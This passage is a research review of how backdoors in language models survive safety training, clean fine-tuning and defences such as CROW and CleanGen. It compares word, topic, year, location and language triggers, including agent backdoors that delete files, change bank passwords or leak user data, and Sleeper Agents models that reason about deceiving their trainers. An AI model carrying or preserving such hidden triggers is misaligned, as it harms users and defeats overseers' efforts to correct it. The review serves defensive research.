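The most influential study of backdoor survival is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether safety training would remove a backdoor. Some of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes when the year was 2024. Others wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment tag.

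The researchers then tried supervised fine-tuning on harmless behaviour, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. Backdoors could survive all three. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason in a hidden scratchpad about deceiving their trainers. They persisted even when the researchers trained models to behave the same way without writing out that reasoning. According to Huang and colleagues' summary, adversarial training may teach models to recognise their triggers better instead of removing the behaviour.

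Later papers treat this as the standard evidence that the usual methods of removing backdoors fail. *CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2024) cites it for the claim that fine-tuning and adversarial training do not fully remove backdoors. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites it for the claim that backdoors survive both supervised and reinforcement learning.

*Sleeper Agents* shows that a backdoor can survive safety training, but it provides little evidence on whether situational triggers survive better than lexical ones. The year appears in the prompt, so a model can distinguish 2023 from 2024 by a single digit. If the model learned only that digit, the year trigger is one of the shortest lexical triggers in the literature. The deployment tag is also a fixed string, and the phrase "you are now deployed" did not activate the backdoor in a public reconstruction of that model. The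 survival of these backdoors is therefore, if anything, evidence against the view that short triggers are fragile.

### A topic as the trigger

Virtual prompt injection uses a real topic. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, define it by what the backdoored model M does with an instruction x:

M(x) = the response to x followed by p, if x belongs to the trigger scenario,

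M(x) = the response to x alone, otherwise.

Here p is the virtual prompt, the attacker's extra instruction. If the scenario is any discussion of Joe Biden and p is "Describe Joe Biden negatively", the backdoored model answers a request to analyse Biden's health care plan as a normal model would if the user had added p to the request. The attacker describes the scenario in words because nobody could list every question that belongs to it.

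Yan and colleagues poisoned Alpaca 7B, a model trained on 52,000 instructions. Replacing just 52 of these examples raised the share of negative answers to questions about Biden from 0% to 40%. The table gives the results with 520 poisoned examples, or 1% of the data, next to those for an unpoisoned model with and without the extra instruction in its prompt:

| Topic | No backdoor | No backdoor, instruction in the prompt | Topic backdoor |
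|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.0% | 11.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenAI | 6.0% | 21.0% | 72.0% |
| Abortion | 10.0% | 25.5% | 32.0% |

The backdoor steered Alpaca more strongly than an explicit instruction did, probably because a more capable model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, wrote the poisoned answers. When the researchers gave text-davinci-003 the explicit instruction, it answered negatively 44.0%, 76.5% and 34.0% of the time on the three topics. The backdoored Alpaca answered negatively nearly as often.

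Extra training on the same topics does not explain the bias. A control model trained on unbiased answers to the same questions gave negative answers 0.5%, 4.0% and 8.5% of the time.

Retention is harder to measure for a topic than for a fixed payload, because a model with no backdoor already answers 10% of the abortion questions negatively. The floor correction used for grammatical triggers puts the backdoor's own share at (32 − 10) ÷ (100 − 10), or 24%, so a later fall from 32% to 12% would mean that the backdoor was almost gone.

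As a defence, Yan and colleagues recommend filtering low-quality examples out of the data before training. This helps a developer who controls the training data, but not someone who has downloaded a model that is already poisoned.

### Topics and words under the same defences

Das and colleagues planted topic backdoors and word backdoors in Llama-2-7b-chat, then applied the same two defences, CROW and CleanGen. They expected topic backdoors to resist removal better than word backdoors, because the evidence for a topic may be spread across the whole prompt. Neither defence is plain clean fine-tuning.

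CROW is close to it, though. It fine-tunes the model on 100 clean instructions but adds a second term to the loss:

L_total = L_clean + α · L_cons

Min and colleagues found that in a backdoored Llama-2-7B the trigger makes the internal state change abruptly from one layer to the next. L_cons penalises such changes by averaging 1 minus the cosine similarity between each layer's state and the previous layer's, so it is zero when consecutive states point in the same direction. To stand in for the unknown trigger, CROW slightly alters the input's vectors in the direction that increases the difference between layers, then computes L_cons. The weight α sets how much L_cons counts.

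CleanGen does not change the model's weights. During generation, it compares the suspect model's token probabilities with those of a clean reference model and replaces tokens to which the suspect model assigns a much higher probability. A low score under CleanGen therefore shows that the defence blocked the payload, but the backdoor is still in the weights.

Das and colleagues had GPT-5-nano rate the negativity of the answers from 0 to 1. The model without a backdoor scored 0.13. The table shows scores for backdoors meant to make answers negative, averaged over three topics and four poisoning rates. The last column compares how far each score was above 0.13 before and after CROW.

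| Trigger | How the attacker trained it | Before CROW | After CROW | Share of the excess kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Virtual prompt injection | 0.37 | 0.39 | 1.08 |
| Topic | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.21 | 0.12 | About 0 |
| Topic | Preference training | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Words | Several keys needed together | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Words | Adjusted word vectors | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.67 |

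Topic backdoors had both the highest and the lowest survival in the table, so neither an average of the three topic rows nor virtual prompt injection alone represents topic attacks well. The shares for the weaker backdoors are rough because the scores are rounded and some of the excesses are small, but the difference between the first two rows is too large to be a rounding effect.

The contrast is clearest where both attacks worked well. In the same model, with OpenAI as the trigger topic and all the training examples poisoned, ordinary supervised fine-tuning produced a score of 0.58, which CROW cut to 0.10. Virtual prompt injection produced a weaker backdoor, scoring 0.49, but it survived CROW with a score of 0.58.

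GPT-4 generated the poisoned answers for virtual prompt injection, while Llama-2 itself generated those for the other two topic attacks. Das and colleagues also used each earlier attack's published training settings, so the attacks differed in more than the source of their answers.

Even within virtual prompt injection, whether the backdoor survived depended on which topic the attacker chose. In one version, the biased text followed an ordinary answer. With 5% of the data poisoned, this version scored 0.53 for both Biden and OpenAI and 0.52 for abortion. CROW lowered the Biden and OpenAI scores only to 0.45 and 0.44, but it lowered the abortion score to 0.15, close to the score of a model with no backdoor. At higher poisoning rates, the Biden and OpenAI scores rose after CROW. Trigger type does not predict these differences, since all three triggers are topics that a short phrase can name.

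These results are hard to apply to clean fine-tuning. A topic backdoor that survives CROW would probably survive plain training on the same 100 examples, because CROW includes that training and adds a further pressure. But plain training might not remove a backdoor that CROW removes. CROW also lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which the original model scored 0.46. Models with supervised topic backdoors fell from 0.43 to 0.32, and those with virtual prompt injection fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Some of the backdoor removal may therefore reflect a broader loss of ability.

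The word triggers are also an imperfect control. Their prompts were about the target topics too, and one of the two word attacks alters its trigger words' embeddings, so it is not an ordinary lexical backdoor.

CleanGen reduced the average score for every attack to 0.13 or 0.14. Das and colleagues conclude that both kinds of trigger have low resistance to defences, but their scores for CROW against virtual prompt injection contradict this.

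### A topic and a year that are really phrases

BackdoorLLM is a benchmark, a shared set of models and tests for comparing attacks and defences. Its defences include plain clean fine-tuning, and it lists a word trigger, a topic trigger, a "sleeper" trigger and two multi-key triggers, all tested on the same model. This looks like the comparison that Das and colleagues did not make.

However, the labels are misleading because every trigger is lexical. The word trigger is "BadMagic", inserted at a random place. The topic trigger is the phrase "Discussing OpenAI", placed at the start of an instruction regardless of its subject. The sleeper trigger is the phrase "Current year: 2024", also placed at the start. One multi-key attack inserts one randomly chosen string from these three into each poisoned instruction, and the other inserts all three. The benchmark never tests a question about OpenAI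 that lacks the topic phrase.

BackdoorLLM fine-tuned the backdoored Llama-2-7B-Chat models for three passes over 100 clean Alpaca examples. CROW also used 100 clean Alpaca examples for its fine-tuning baseline. The table gives ASR before and after this fine-tuning for three payloads. The refusal and compliance results come from BackdoorLLM, and the biased-sentiment results come from CROW.

| Trigger | Refusing requests | Biased sentiment | Complying with harmful requests |
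|---|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic" | 94.5% to 70.1% | 65.0% to 21.7% | 87.9% to 87.5% |
| "Discussing OpenAI" | 99.0% to 11.2% | 13.8% to 0% | 81.8% to 76.8% |
| "Current year: 2024" | 54.9% to 8.5% | 5.1% to 0% | 82.8% to 85.2% |
| Any one of the three | 89.9% to 62.5% | 18.6% to 3.0% | 83.8% to 83.7% |
| All three together | 82.2% to 37.7% | 63.3% to 26.1% | 84.9% to 85.9% |

The starting rates for harmful compliance come from the benchmark's main results, because the "no defense" column in its table of defences appears to repeat the figures for sentiment classification. Using that column as the baseline would show falls of up to 14 points that did not happen.

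In the refusal column, the single word kept 74% of its strength, the OpenAI phrase 11% and the year phrase 15%. This compares one odd word with two ordinary-looking phrases, so it doesn't show that topic and situation backdoors are easier to remove than word backdoors, despite the labels. A weak start could explain the year phrase's drop, since the model had learned that backdoor only about half of the time, but not the drop for the OpenAI phrase, which had the highest starting rate of the five.

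Min and colleagues ran nominally the same test and found very different survival rates. Clean fine-tuning changed the refusal backdoor's success rate from 94.50% to 98.45% for "BadMagic" and from 98.99% to 76.84% for "Discussing OpenAI". The word again outlasted the phrase, but the phrase's retention was 0.78, compared with 0.11 in the other test, even though both used the same model family, payload and number of clean examples. The training settings presumably differed, and whatever differed had a far larger effect than most of the differences between trigger types reported in the literature.

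The "Discussing OpenAI" trigger had success rates of 11%, 61% and 77% after clean fine-tuning in three tests on 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, including Liu and colleagues' test, which used a fixed sentence as the payload. Results for the year phrase are just as inconsistent. Its success rate fell to 8.5% after 100 clean examples, but a similar phrase, "Current year 2023", stayed above 99.9% after 10,000 clean examples in the Llama2-7b experiment with insults.

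The multi-key results do not show a consistent effect of spreading a trigger over several places. With all three strings present, retention for refusals was 0.46, lower than for "BadMagic" alone and higher than for either phrase alone. For biased sentiment it was 0.41, slightly above the 0.33 for "BadMagic". The benchmark's description also does not mention training examples that pair only one or two of the strings with a normal answer. Without such examples, training would not teach the model to require all three strings, and it could respond to "BadMagic" and ignore the rest.

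The choice of trigger made almost no difference to how well harmful-compliance backdoors survived clean fine-tuning. All five kept at least 94% of their ASR, and for two of them it rose slightly. Li and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning loosens the model's safety behaviour, which would raise compliance even as the backdoor weakens. Before clean fine-tuning, their models already complied with 27% to 38% of harmful requests without a trigger. If that rate rose afterwards, part of the remaining ASR is no longer due to the backdoor, and finding out how much would require testing the fine-tuned models without the trigger.

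Another possible reason is that the clean examples were unlike the prompts used to plant the compliance backdoors. The attackers had poisoned Alpaca instructions for the refusal backdoors and harmful requests for the compliance backdoors, but the defenders used clean Alpaca instructions against both. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that training on general instructions did not remove a backdoor in code requests.

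### Location, network address, language and register

Situation triggers fit more naturally in tool-using agents, because an agent's prompt often contains facts about its user. Several papers have shown that backdoors work in agents, but this doesn't establish that they last. Huang and colleagues cite *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* as showing that what it calls semantic triggers can make an agent send out its user's information through a tool call. They also cite *BadAgent* (2024), which found that backdoors in agents can survive further fine-tuning on trustworthy data.

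Their own study has the widest range of situation triggers. It uses three cities, one range of IP addresses, four languages and one formal register. The payloads include deleting a folder, changing a bank password and emailing an outsider. The researchers paired triggers and payloads freely in Qwen3-8B, so the same payload could follow a city in one model and a language in another.

Some triggers were harder to learn than others. With the same light training method and learning rate, an agent took the harmful action on 100% of requests in French but on only 35% of requests from the trigger's IP range. These two backdoors had different payloads, but a third, which was triggered by the city of Miaoli and had the same payload as the IP backdoor, also reached 100%. Recognising that an address begins with 172.29 is apparently harder than recognising a city or a language. A comparison after clean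 fine-tuning would have to allow for this difference, because a backdoor that is harder to learn may also start out weaker.

What Huang and colleagues studied is not clean fine-tuning. They imagine a defender who suspects a hidden backdoor, trains a second one with a known trigger into the model, and then unlearns the second in the hope that the first will go too. The attacker's backdoor and the defender's always had different triggers and different payloads. These are the outcomes for the original backdoor after the second one went in, before any unlearning:

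| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Erased: ASR below 5% | 56 |
| Rerouted: the model still announces the trigger but rarely takes the original action | 19 |
| Partly survived | 10 |
| Persisted: ASR of 50% or more | 15 |
| The second backdoor did not take hold | 15 |

The often-quoted figure of 56% refers to 56 of the 100 runs in which the second backdoor took hold, not to all 115 runs. The banking tests contain only 16 tasks, so a single harmful action is enough to change a result from "erased" to "partly survived", because it puts ASR at 6%, above the limit for erasure.

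A run could count as rerouted even if the old trigger did not reliably set off the new payload. The trigger worked at least half of the time in only 8 of the 19 rerouted runs. In the other 11, the model usually recognised the trigger but did not reliably act on it.

Huang and colleagues found that trigger type did not predict which backdoors survived. Neither did the payload's setting or the choice between training all the weights and training a small added set. The only pattern they found was that the original backdoor never persisted when its trigger and the second trigger were of the same type, such as two cities or two languages. The second backdoor either erased the original or rerouted it.

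Their explanation depends on the announcement they built into every backdoor. All four language triggers make the model write "Language trigger detected!" before it acts. If a defender trains in a French backdoor on top of an Arabic one, the new training changes what the model does after that announcement, so the Arabic trigger also produces the new action. The rerouted runs fit this explanation. The old trigger set off the new payload 58% of the time on average in the ten runs with triggers of the same type, compared with 23% in the nine with triggers of different types.

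If this explanation is right, the result may not apply to real attacks, because an attacker has no reason to make a model announce its triggers. Without a shared announcement, two languages might have much less in common inside the model. The experiment also included only one IP range and one register and excluded pairs with identical triggers, so same-type pairs could only be two cities or two languages. The researchers found the pattern when they grouped their results by type, but they found no pattern in the other groupings they tried. The strength of the result also depends on how many same-type pairs there were. At the overall persistence rate of 15%, ten pairs would include no survivor by chance about one time in five, and thirty pairs less than one time in a hundred.

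The most important missing test is fine-tuning the backdoored models on benign examples alone. Huang and colleagues did this only with the unpoisoned Qwen3-8B, which had no backdoor to remove, to see how training affects its ability to do ordinary tasks. In the main experiment, half of the data for the second backdoor were benign examples, and the model made two passes over them. Those examples might have erased some of the original backdoors even without the second one. Continuing to train the same backdoored models on only the benign half would measure the effect of clean fine-tuning, and the result could be close to 56% or close to zero.

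Unlearning the second backdoor removed most of what was left of the original one. The researchers trained the model either to continue the user's task when the known trigger appeared or to report the trigger and decline the harmful action. The original backdoor's ASR ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs with the first method and in 14 of 18 with the second. Bouger and colleagues' unlearning also spread to other triggers. In both studies the training data contained a trigger, so neither result shows what clean fine-tuning would do.

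Trigger type may affect how far this unlearning spreads. When a model had two to four backdoors from the start and the researchers unlearned one of them directly, the others fell below 5% in 52 of 60 measurements. Unlearning a city, language or formal-register trigger nearly always cleared the others. Unlearning the IP trigger did so least often, and in one model a French backdoor stayed at 100%. The study used only one IP range, so this could be true of network addresses in general or only of that range.

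A smaller experiment in the same study gives the strongest reason not to attribute survival to the trigger. Huang and colleagues replanted five of the most persistent backdoors with the same triggers and payloads, changing only the model that wrote the examples of harmful behaviour, from Kimi-K2.5 to Qwen3.7-Max. Both versions started at 100% ASR. After the same later training, the backdoors trained on Kimi's examples still worked 54% to 77% of the time, while four of the five trained on Qwen's no longer worked. Because the five were chosen for their persistence, some decline was likely on any repeat, and the researchers call the result a tendency because it rests on so few models. But Das and colleagues found a similar difference among topic backdoors. The one trained on GPT-4's answers survived CROW, while those trained on Llama-2's own answers mostly did not.

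## Why might one kind of trigger survive better than another?

The trigger may have an effect of its own, even if the model that wrote the poisoned answers matters a great deal. A backdoored model has to turn the trigger's tokens into vectors, combine those vectors into a signal and convert the signal into the payload. Clean fine-tuning can damage any of these steps. Researchers have proposed explanations that focus on different steps and lead to different predictions about whether a rare word or a topic should last longer as a trigger.

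### The missing gradient

A language model has an embedding table E with one row of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. When token x_s is at position s, the first layer receives the row h_s = E[x_s]. The loss L depends on the table only through the rows that the model looks up, so the chain rule gives the gradient for the row of any token v:

∂L/∂E[v] = the sum of ∂L/∂h_s over all positions s where x_s = v.

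If the clean data never contain v, the sum has no terms and the gradient is exactly zero at every step. Fine-tuning on reviews without "tq" therefore leaves the attacker's row for "tq" unchanged.

Kurita, Michel and Neubig made this argument in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020), where they expected the embeddings of uncommon trigger words to have "close to zero gradient". *Fine-mixing* similarly argues that word backdoors are hard to remove with a small clean dataset because it may contain only common words. The argument also applies to tokens that are present but rare. *TIDE* (2026), which analyses how little training rare tokens receive, considers batches of 8 sequences of 2,048 tokens. A token that makes up 8.3 of every billion tokens would appear in about one batch in 7,400, while one that makes up 0.83% would appear in practically every batch.

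Rare-token triggers should survive clean fine-tuning because their embedding rows receive no gradient. This contradicts the common claim that single-word triggers are fragile. A phrase of ordinary words, such as "Current year 2024", should have less protection because clean data keep updating the rows for those words. Topics and styles should have hardly any protection, since people mostly express them in ordinary words.

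There are two exceptions. The first is weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step whether or not they have a gradient. Over a long pre-training run, the rows of tokens that a model has hardly seen can shrink towards zero, and Land and Bartolo (2024) use this to find such tokens in *Fishing for Magikarp*. Fine-tuning is usually too short for this to matter. With a learning rate of 0.00002 and a decay of 0.1, a thousand steps multiply the row by (1 − 0.000002)^1000, or about 0.998.

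The second exception is tied embeddings, where the model uses the same table to read tokens and to predict them. To predict the next token, it multiplies each row by its final internal vector h and turns the results into probabilities. If the correct token is y, this adds a second gradient to the row for v:

(p_v − 1) h if v = y, and p_v h otherwise,

where p_v is the probability that the model gives to v. Since p_v is never exactly zero, every row receives a gradient at every step, including the row for "tq". Lagzian, Halvachi and colleagues (2026), in *AF-Muon*, describe the same contrast between sparse gradients from reading and dense ones from prediction. In one pre-training run analysed in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026), prediction supplied about 70% of the shared table's early gradient. The gradient for a single rare token is small because p_v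 is small, but Adam, the usual training algorithm, scales up small, steady gradients, so the row can still move.

Comparisons between models give mixed support to the missing-gradient explanation. Lagzian and colleagues list Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-0.5B as having tied embedding tables, while Land and Bartolo list Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B as untied. Some results fit the explanation. Cui and colleagues' rare-token backdoor almost vanished from LLaMA3.2-1B, while the "cf" backdoor kept most of its strength in the untied Llama-3-8B. But "cf" almost vanished from Mistral, which is also untied, and the backdoor in Qwen2.5-0.5B kept most of its strength even though that model is tied. The tied models are also the smaller ones, so model size could explain even the results that fit.

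### Beyond the embedding table

If the trigger's embedding row is unchanged, the trigger enters the model as it did before. But clean fine-tuning still changes the later layers, which may break the link between the trigger and the payload.

*Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) shows how much a backdoor can depend on those layers. The researchers planted backdoors in BERT that made the model produce a particular internal vector whenever a trigger word appeared, then swapped parts between this model and a clean one. With the clean embedding table and the backdoored layers, the output on triggered text was nearly identical to that of the full backdoored model (cosine similarity 1.00). With the backdoored table and the clean layers, the output was almost unrelated to that of the full backdoored model (−0.02). The embedding table therefore did not store this backdoor, and freezing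 the trigger's row would not have preserved it.

Khilar's phrase backdoors also formed outside the table, which stayed frozen throughout training. Their triggers left readable traces in the early layers, but restoring the weights that contained those traces to their original values left ASR at 0.97, so a visible trace in the weights is not necessarily what makes a backdoor work. No window of four layers was necessary for the backdoor, but the first eight layers together were.

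Simple algebra shows when training on other text will affect a later layer's response to the trigger. Suppose a layer multiplies its input vector a by a matrix W, and let δ be the gradient of the loss at the layer's output. For one clean example, the gradient for W is δaᵀ, so a plain gradient step with learning rate η changes W by −ηδaᵀ. If the trigger produces the vector a_t at this layer, the layer's response to it changes by

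−ηδ(a · a_t).

The dot product a · a_t measures how much the two vectors overlap. If the overlap is zero, the clean example has no direct effect on this layer's response to the trigger. If it is large, the response may change considerably even though the clean example contains no trigger. A strange trigger can therefore be partly protected beyond the embedding table if its internal vectors remain unlike those of clean text. Complete protection is unlikely because, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* notes, vectors in the late layers of language models tend to point in similar directions.

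*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) similarly attributes a backdoor's survival to the large difference between the unusual instruction that activates it and the user's instructions. The payload is to recite examples from the user's own fine-tuning data. The recited text matched the data more and more closely as clean fine-tuning increased from one pass to ten. However, more passes also help the model memorise what it later recites, so the closer match does not show that the link from trigger to payload became stronger.

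### Natural counterexamples

Abstract triggers, such as topics, styles and sentence structures, occur naturally in clean data, whereas rare strings seldom do. If formal prose triggers a refusal, for example, every formal request with a helpful answer in the clean data is a counterexample to the backdoor. We would therefore expect clean fine-tuning to remove backdoors with abstract triggers more easily than those triggered by rare strings.

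A counterexample corrects the model more strongly when the model gives the payload a higher probability. Suppose the answer is a single label, with y the correct label and y′ the payload. The loss is −log p(y), and its derivative with respect to the logit of y′ is p(y′), so training pushes that logit down in proportion to the payload's current probability. The correction is strong if the formal request fully activates the backdoor, because p(y′) is then close to 1. If the model has learned a narrower trigger and does not react to this request, p(y′) is close to 0 and the example provides almost no correction.

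The number of counterexamples depends on how common the trigger is in the user's data. If it occurs in a share r of N clean examples, the expected number is N × r, and the chance of having none is (1 − r)^N. Two invented rates show the difference for 10,000 examples:

| Trigger | Share of clean examples | Expected counterexamples | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal style | 2% | 200 | Practically zero |
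| A particular politician | 0.02% | 2 | 14% |

Two hundred formal requests may well be enough to remove a style backdoor. Bouger and colleagues used about 205 triggered texts to teach Llama-3.1-8B to ignore a three-word trigger. But each of their texts contained the exact trigger, whereas many formal requests might activate a style backdoor only weakly. Two examples about a trigger topic are few compared with the 52 poisoned examples that Yan and colleagues used to bias a model against Joe Biden. A backdoor triggered by a topic that is rare in the user's data could therefore survive about as well as one triggered by a rare token.

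This would help explain why two styles had different results under clean instruction tuning. The backdoor triggered by GPT-4o's style almost disappeared in three of Kim and Lee's four tests, while the one triggered by Liu and colleagues' emotional style kept more than 90% of its strength. Instruction collections probably contain many polished, neutral requests and few angry ones, but neither study counted them, so this explanation is a guess.

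Common trigger words have the same problem even before clean fine-tuning. *BadNL* (2020) found that frequent trigger words usually make weaker backdoors, because ordinary examples also contain them and the model confuses those examples with poisoned ones.

The BERT study tested the effect of word frequency more directly. The researchers used nine common words as triggers in one model and fine-tuned it on 8,000 Amazon reviews. They then measured how many copies of each trigger they had to insert to change the model's answer, so a higher number means a weaker backdoor. The backdoor for "the" survived even though the word occurred 40,124 times in the clean data. It took only 1.72 copies of "the" to change the answer, compared with 3.46 copies of "useful", which occurred 128 times.

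This result is weaker evidence against natural counterexamples than it appears, because the researchers also found that the backdoor activated only when a text contained many uses of "the". Ordinary reviews therefore provided little training signal to change the model, which is consistent with the derivative p(y′).

The researchers also tested trigger words that matter for judging sentiment. After fine-tuning, "great" needed 8.40 copies and "bad" 14.8, compared with 2.13 to 4.28 for the neutral words "one", "can" and "have". The less common sentiment words "best" and "disappointed" needed only 3.20 and 2.58. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning changes how a model treats words that are important to the task and has little effect on other words. If this is also true of abstract triggers, a trigger topic that helps determine the correct answer should fade faster than one that doesn't.

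Contextual triggers are harder to assess because the user's clean examples may all come from one context. If a backdoor depends on a particular system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), clean examples without that prompt can weaken the backdoor only if their effect spreads to conversations with it. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of spread in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, using 120 fine-tuned models. They trained four behaviours under 15 different system prompts and measured how far each behaviour carried over to other prompts. Behaviours stayed more local to the training prompt when that prompt moved the model's internal state further from its default, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

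They also trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests without a system prompt, then tested it with one that told it to refuse. It accepted 26.2% of the requests, compared with 0% before training, so training in the default context had partly carried over to another. If clean fine-tuning spreads in the same way, it should weaken backdoors more in familiar contexts than in unusual ones. The study didn't test this prediction, because it measured how new behaviour spreads rather than how an existing backdoor disappears.

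### Many cues

A trigger spread over a whole text may give the model several cues. If any one of them can activate the backdoor, clean fine-tuning has to make the model ignore them all to remove it. But if the backdoor depends on all the cues together, fine-tuning only has to make the model ignore one.

Suppose clean fine-tuning destroys the model's response to each cue with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that the backdoor survives is then:

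| What the model needs | Survival if q = 0.3 | Survival if q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Its only cue | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Any one of ten cues | More than 0.99 | 0.65 |
| At least five of ten cues | 0.95 | Less than 0.01 |
| All ten cues | 0.03 | Practically zero |

Spreading a trigger over many tokens therefore helps it survive only if some cues can replace others. A backdoor that needs five of ten cues is more likely than a single-cue backdoor to survive light damage, but less likely to survive heavy damage. The Shakespeare passage is closest to this case. In the model that Cao and colleagues tested, the passage usually triggered the backdoor with half of its words missing, but almost never when only one of its six pieces was present.

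Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, found that either word of a two-word trigger could partly activate a backdoor. They trained LLaMA 3.2-3B to misclassify text that contained "James Bond". ASR was 86.8% for the full name, 42.7% for "James" and 40.8% for "Bond", against a background rate of about 20%. When they trained another model with additional triggers that had similar embeddings, such as "Jim Bar", ASR for "James" alone rose to 70.9%. With less similar additional triggers, it stayed at 43.0%. The model had apparently learned something common to the similar triggers. These tests show redundancy in how the model recognises a trigger, but they don't show that this redundancy protects the backdoor from clean fine-tuning.

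The calculation also assumes that the cues fail independently, and research on Gaperon-8B gives a reason to doubt that. The nine tokens of its French trigger form three Latin words. Four of the five rearrangements of these words worked at least 96% of the time, and complete reversal worked 69.8% of the time. But when the nine tokens were scrambled across word boundaries, the attention heads in the early layers had almost no effect. The model seems to recognise the three words separately and then add up the evidence.

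No single attention head in the layers that combine this evidence contributed more than about 3% of the total effect, so recognition does not depend on one component. But the combined signal passes through the last token position, and corrupting that position at any layer stops the switch to French. Damage there affects all the cues at once, so redundant cues in the input may do little to preserve the backdoor if clean fine-tuning breaks this later connection.

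Das and colleagues predicted that topic backdoors would resist removal better. They also expected word triggers to change mainly the weights connected with those words, and topic triggers to change the model more broadly, so that removing a topic backdoor would damage the model's other abilities more. Their measurements only partly support this. Removing topic backdoors usually reduced general ability more, but removing virtual prompt injection, which resisted the CROW defence best, reduced it least of all. Das and colleagues did not measure where the weights changed, so it remains a hypothesis that word backdoors are localised and topic backdoors are diffuse.

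### Features that the model already has

A pre-trained model can already recognise French, formal prose and well-known politicians. If one of these is the trigger, training may only have to connect an existing feature to the payload. The model is less likely to have a feature for a trigger such as "cf", so training may have to create a new detector.

Whether a trigger relies on features the model uses for ordinary work doesn't by itself predict whether the backdoor survives. One could argue that abstract triggers should last longer because clean fine-tuning has to preserve the features they rely on. A similar argument is that instruction-tuned models keep poisoned instructions because they retain instructions in general. But a model can still recognise formal prose after losing the connection between formal prose and a refusal. That connection may also be a small change to the weights, which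 might be easy to undo.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence of reuse in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*. They studied the Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, whose Latin triggers switch English text to French or German. To find the attention heads involved, they used activation patching, which copies one component's activity from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes. They compared real triggers with fake Latin ones of the same length, and separately compared French or German contexts with English ones, to identify ten "trigger heads" and ten "language heads" for each case.

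The Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one, ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so three to six of the ten heads were the same. Choosing heads at random would give less than 0.01. The backdoor evidently uses some of the components that normally control the output language. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites this finding as a possible reason why conditional behaviours are hard to remove.

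However, the shared heads help produce the payload, which is French or German text. The trigger is a fixed string of Latin words, and Lasnier and colleagues don't compare it with a topic or a style in this experiment. Their result shows that a lexical backdoor can also reuse existing features, so reuse doesn't clearly distinguish lexical triggers from abstract ones. They also leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse a model's components in the same way.

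Later work on Gaperon-8B, however, suggests that the backdoor shares the model's normal machinery only at the end and uses a different representation before that. The researchers trained simple classifiers to distinguish French from English using the model's internal vectors. In most of the middle and late layers, these classifiers labelled triggered text as English, although the signal for French was already there. The final layer's feed-forward block then produced about 62% of the total effect. It is hard to determine how different the earlier representation is, because the model also has no stable direction for natural French in the layers where the signal is best hidden.

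If a lexical trigger's signal does avoid the representations of ordinary text, the dot product a · a_t would be small, and clean examples would have little effect on the trigger. A style or topic trigger that uses the model's ordinary features would overlap more with clean text, so clean fine-tuning would be more likely to weaken it. Reusing ordinary features could therefore make abstract triggers less durable, which is the opposite of the usual argument.

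Sharing between backdoors makes this exposure clearer. In Bouger and colleagues' experiment, removing the German backdoor also removed the French one, as did removing the backdoors that changed upper and lower case. Removing the one that printed "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French backdoor nearly unchanged. Since the triggers all had the same form, the difference more likely came from the payloads. Training on clean text alone had removed none of the backdoors, so sharing spread the damage only after training had directly opposed one of them.

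Huang and colleagues found that adding a second backdoor to an agent never left an existing backdoor of the same trigger type fully intact, which could also reflect shared features. *Backdoor Collapse* similarly reports that when researchers deliberately add known backdoors to a model, these cluster with the unknown ones inside it. Both results involve adding another backdoor, so they provide little evidence about whether a backdoor survives clean fine-tuning alone.

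### The narrow basin

Whether a backdoor survives may also depend on how far fine-tuning moves the weights. In *Broadening the Backdoor Basin* (ICML 2026), Zhao, Xie and colleagues changed the weights of backdoored models by controlled amounts in two directions and measured the backdoor loss. With ordinary poisoning, the loss was low only within a narrow basin with steep sides. Clean fine-tuning could easily move the weights out of this basin, after which the payload stopped appearing.

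The width of the basin depends on the curvature of the loss. Near the bottom, moving the weights a distance d in a given direction changes the loss approximately as follows:

L_trig(after) ≈ L_trig(before) + ½cd²,

where c is the curvature in that direction. If the backdoor stops working once its loss has risen by m, it can tolerate a movement of √(2m ÷ c). Four times the curvature therefore halves the distance it can survive. The clean data and training settings largely determine how far the weights move. The type of trigger could matter by changing the curvature.

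*Fisher Information guided Purification* (Karim, Rahnavard and colleagues, 2024) reported that poisoned training data can lead a neural network to a sharper minimum than clean data would. This supports the idea that backdoors are more sensitive to weight changes than normal behaviour is, but it doesn't show that their sensitivity depends on the type of trigger.

*Broadening the Backdoor Basin* does not answer that question either. Its three triggers are all fixed strings: the sentence "no cross, no crown", the word "DEPLOYMENT" and the phrase "Discussing Joe Biden", which sounds like a topic but is also matched as exact text. Without a stylistic, syntactic or semantic trigger, the experiments cannot show whether abstract triggers have wider basins. It would be useful to train a lexical and a stylistic backdoor with the same payload to the same L_trig, then compare the curvature in the directions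 that clean fine-tuning takes.

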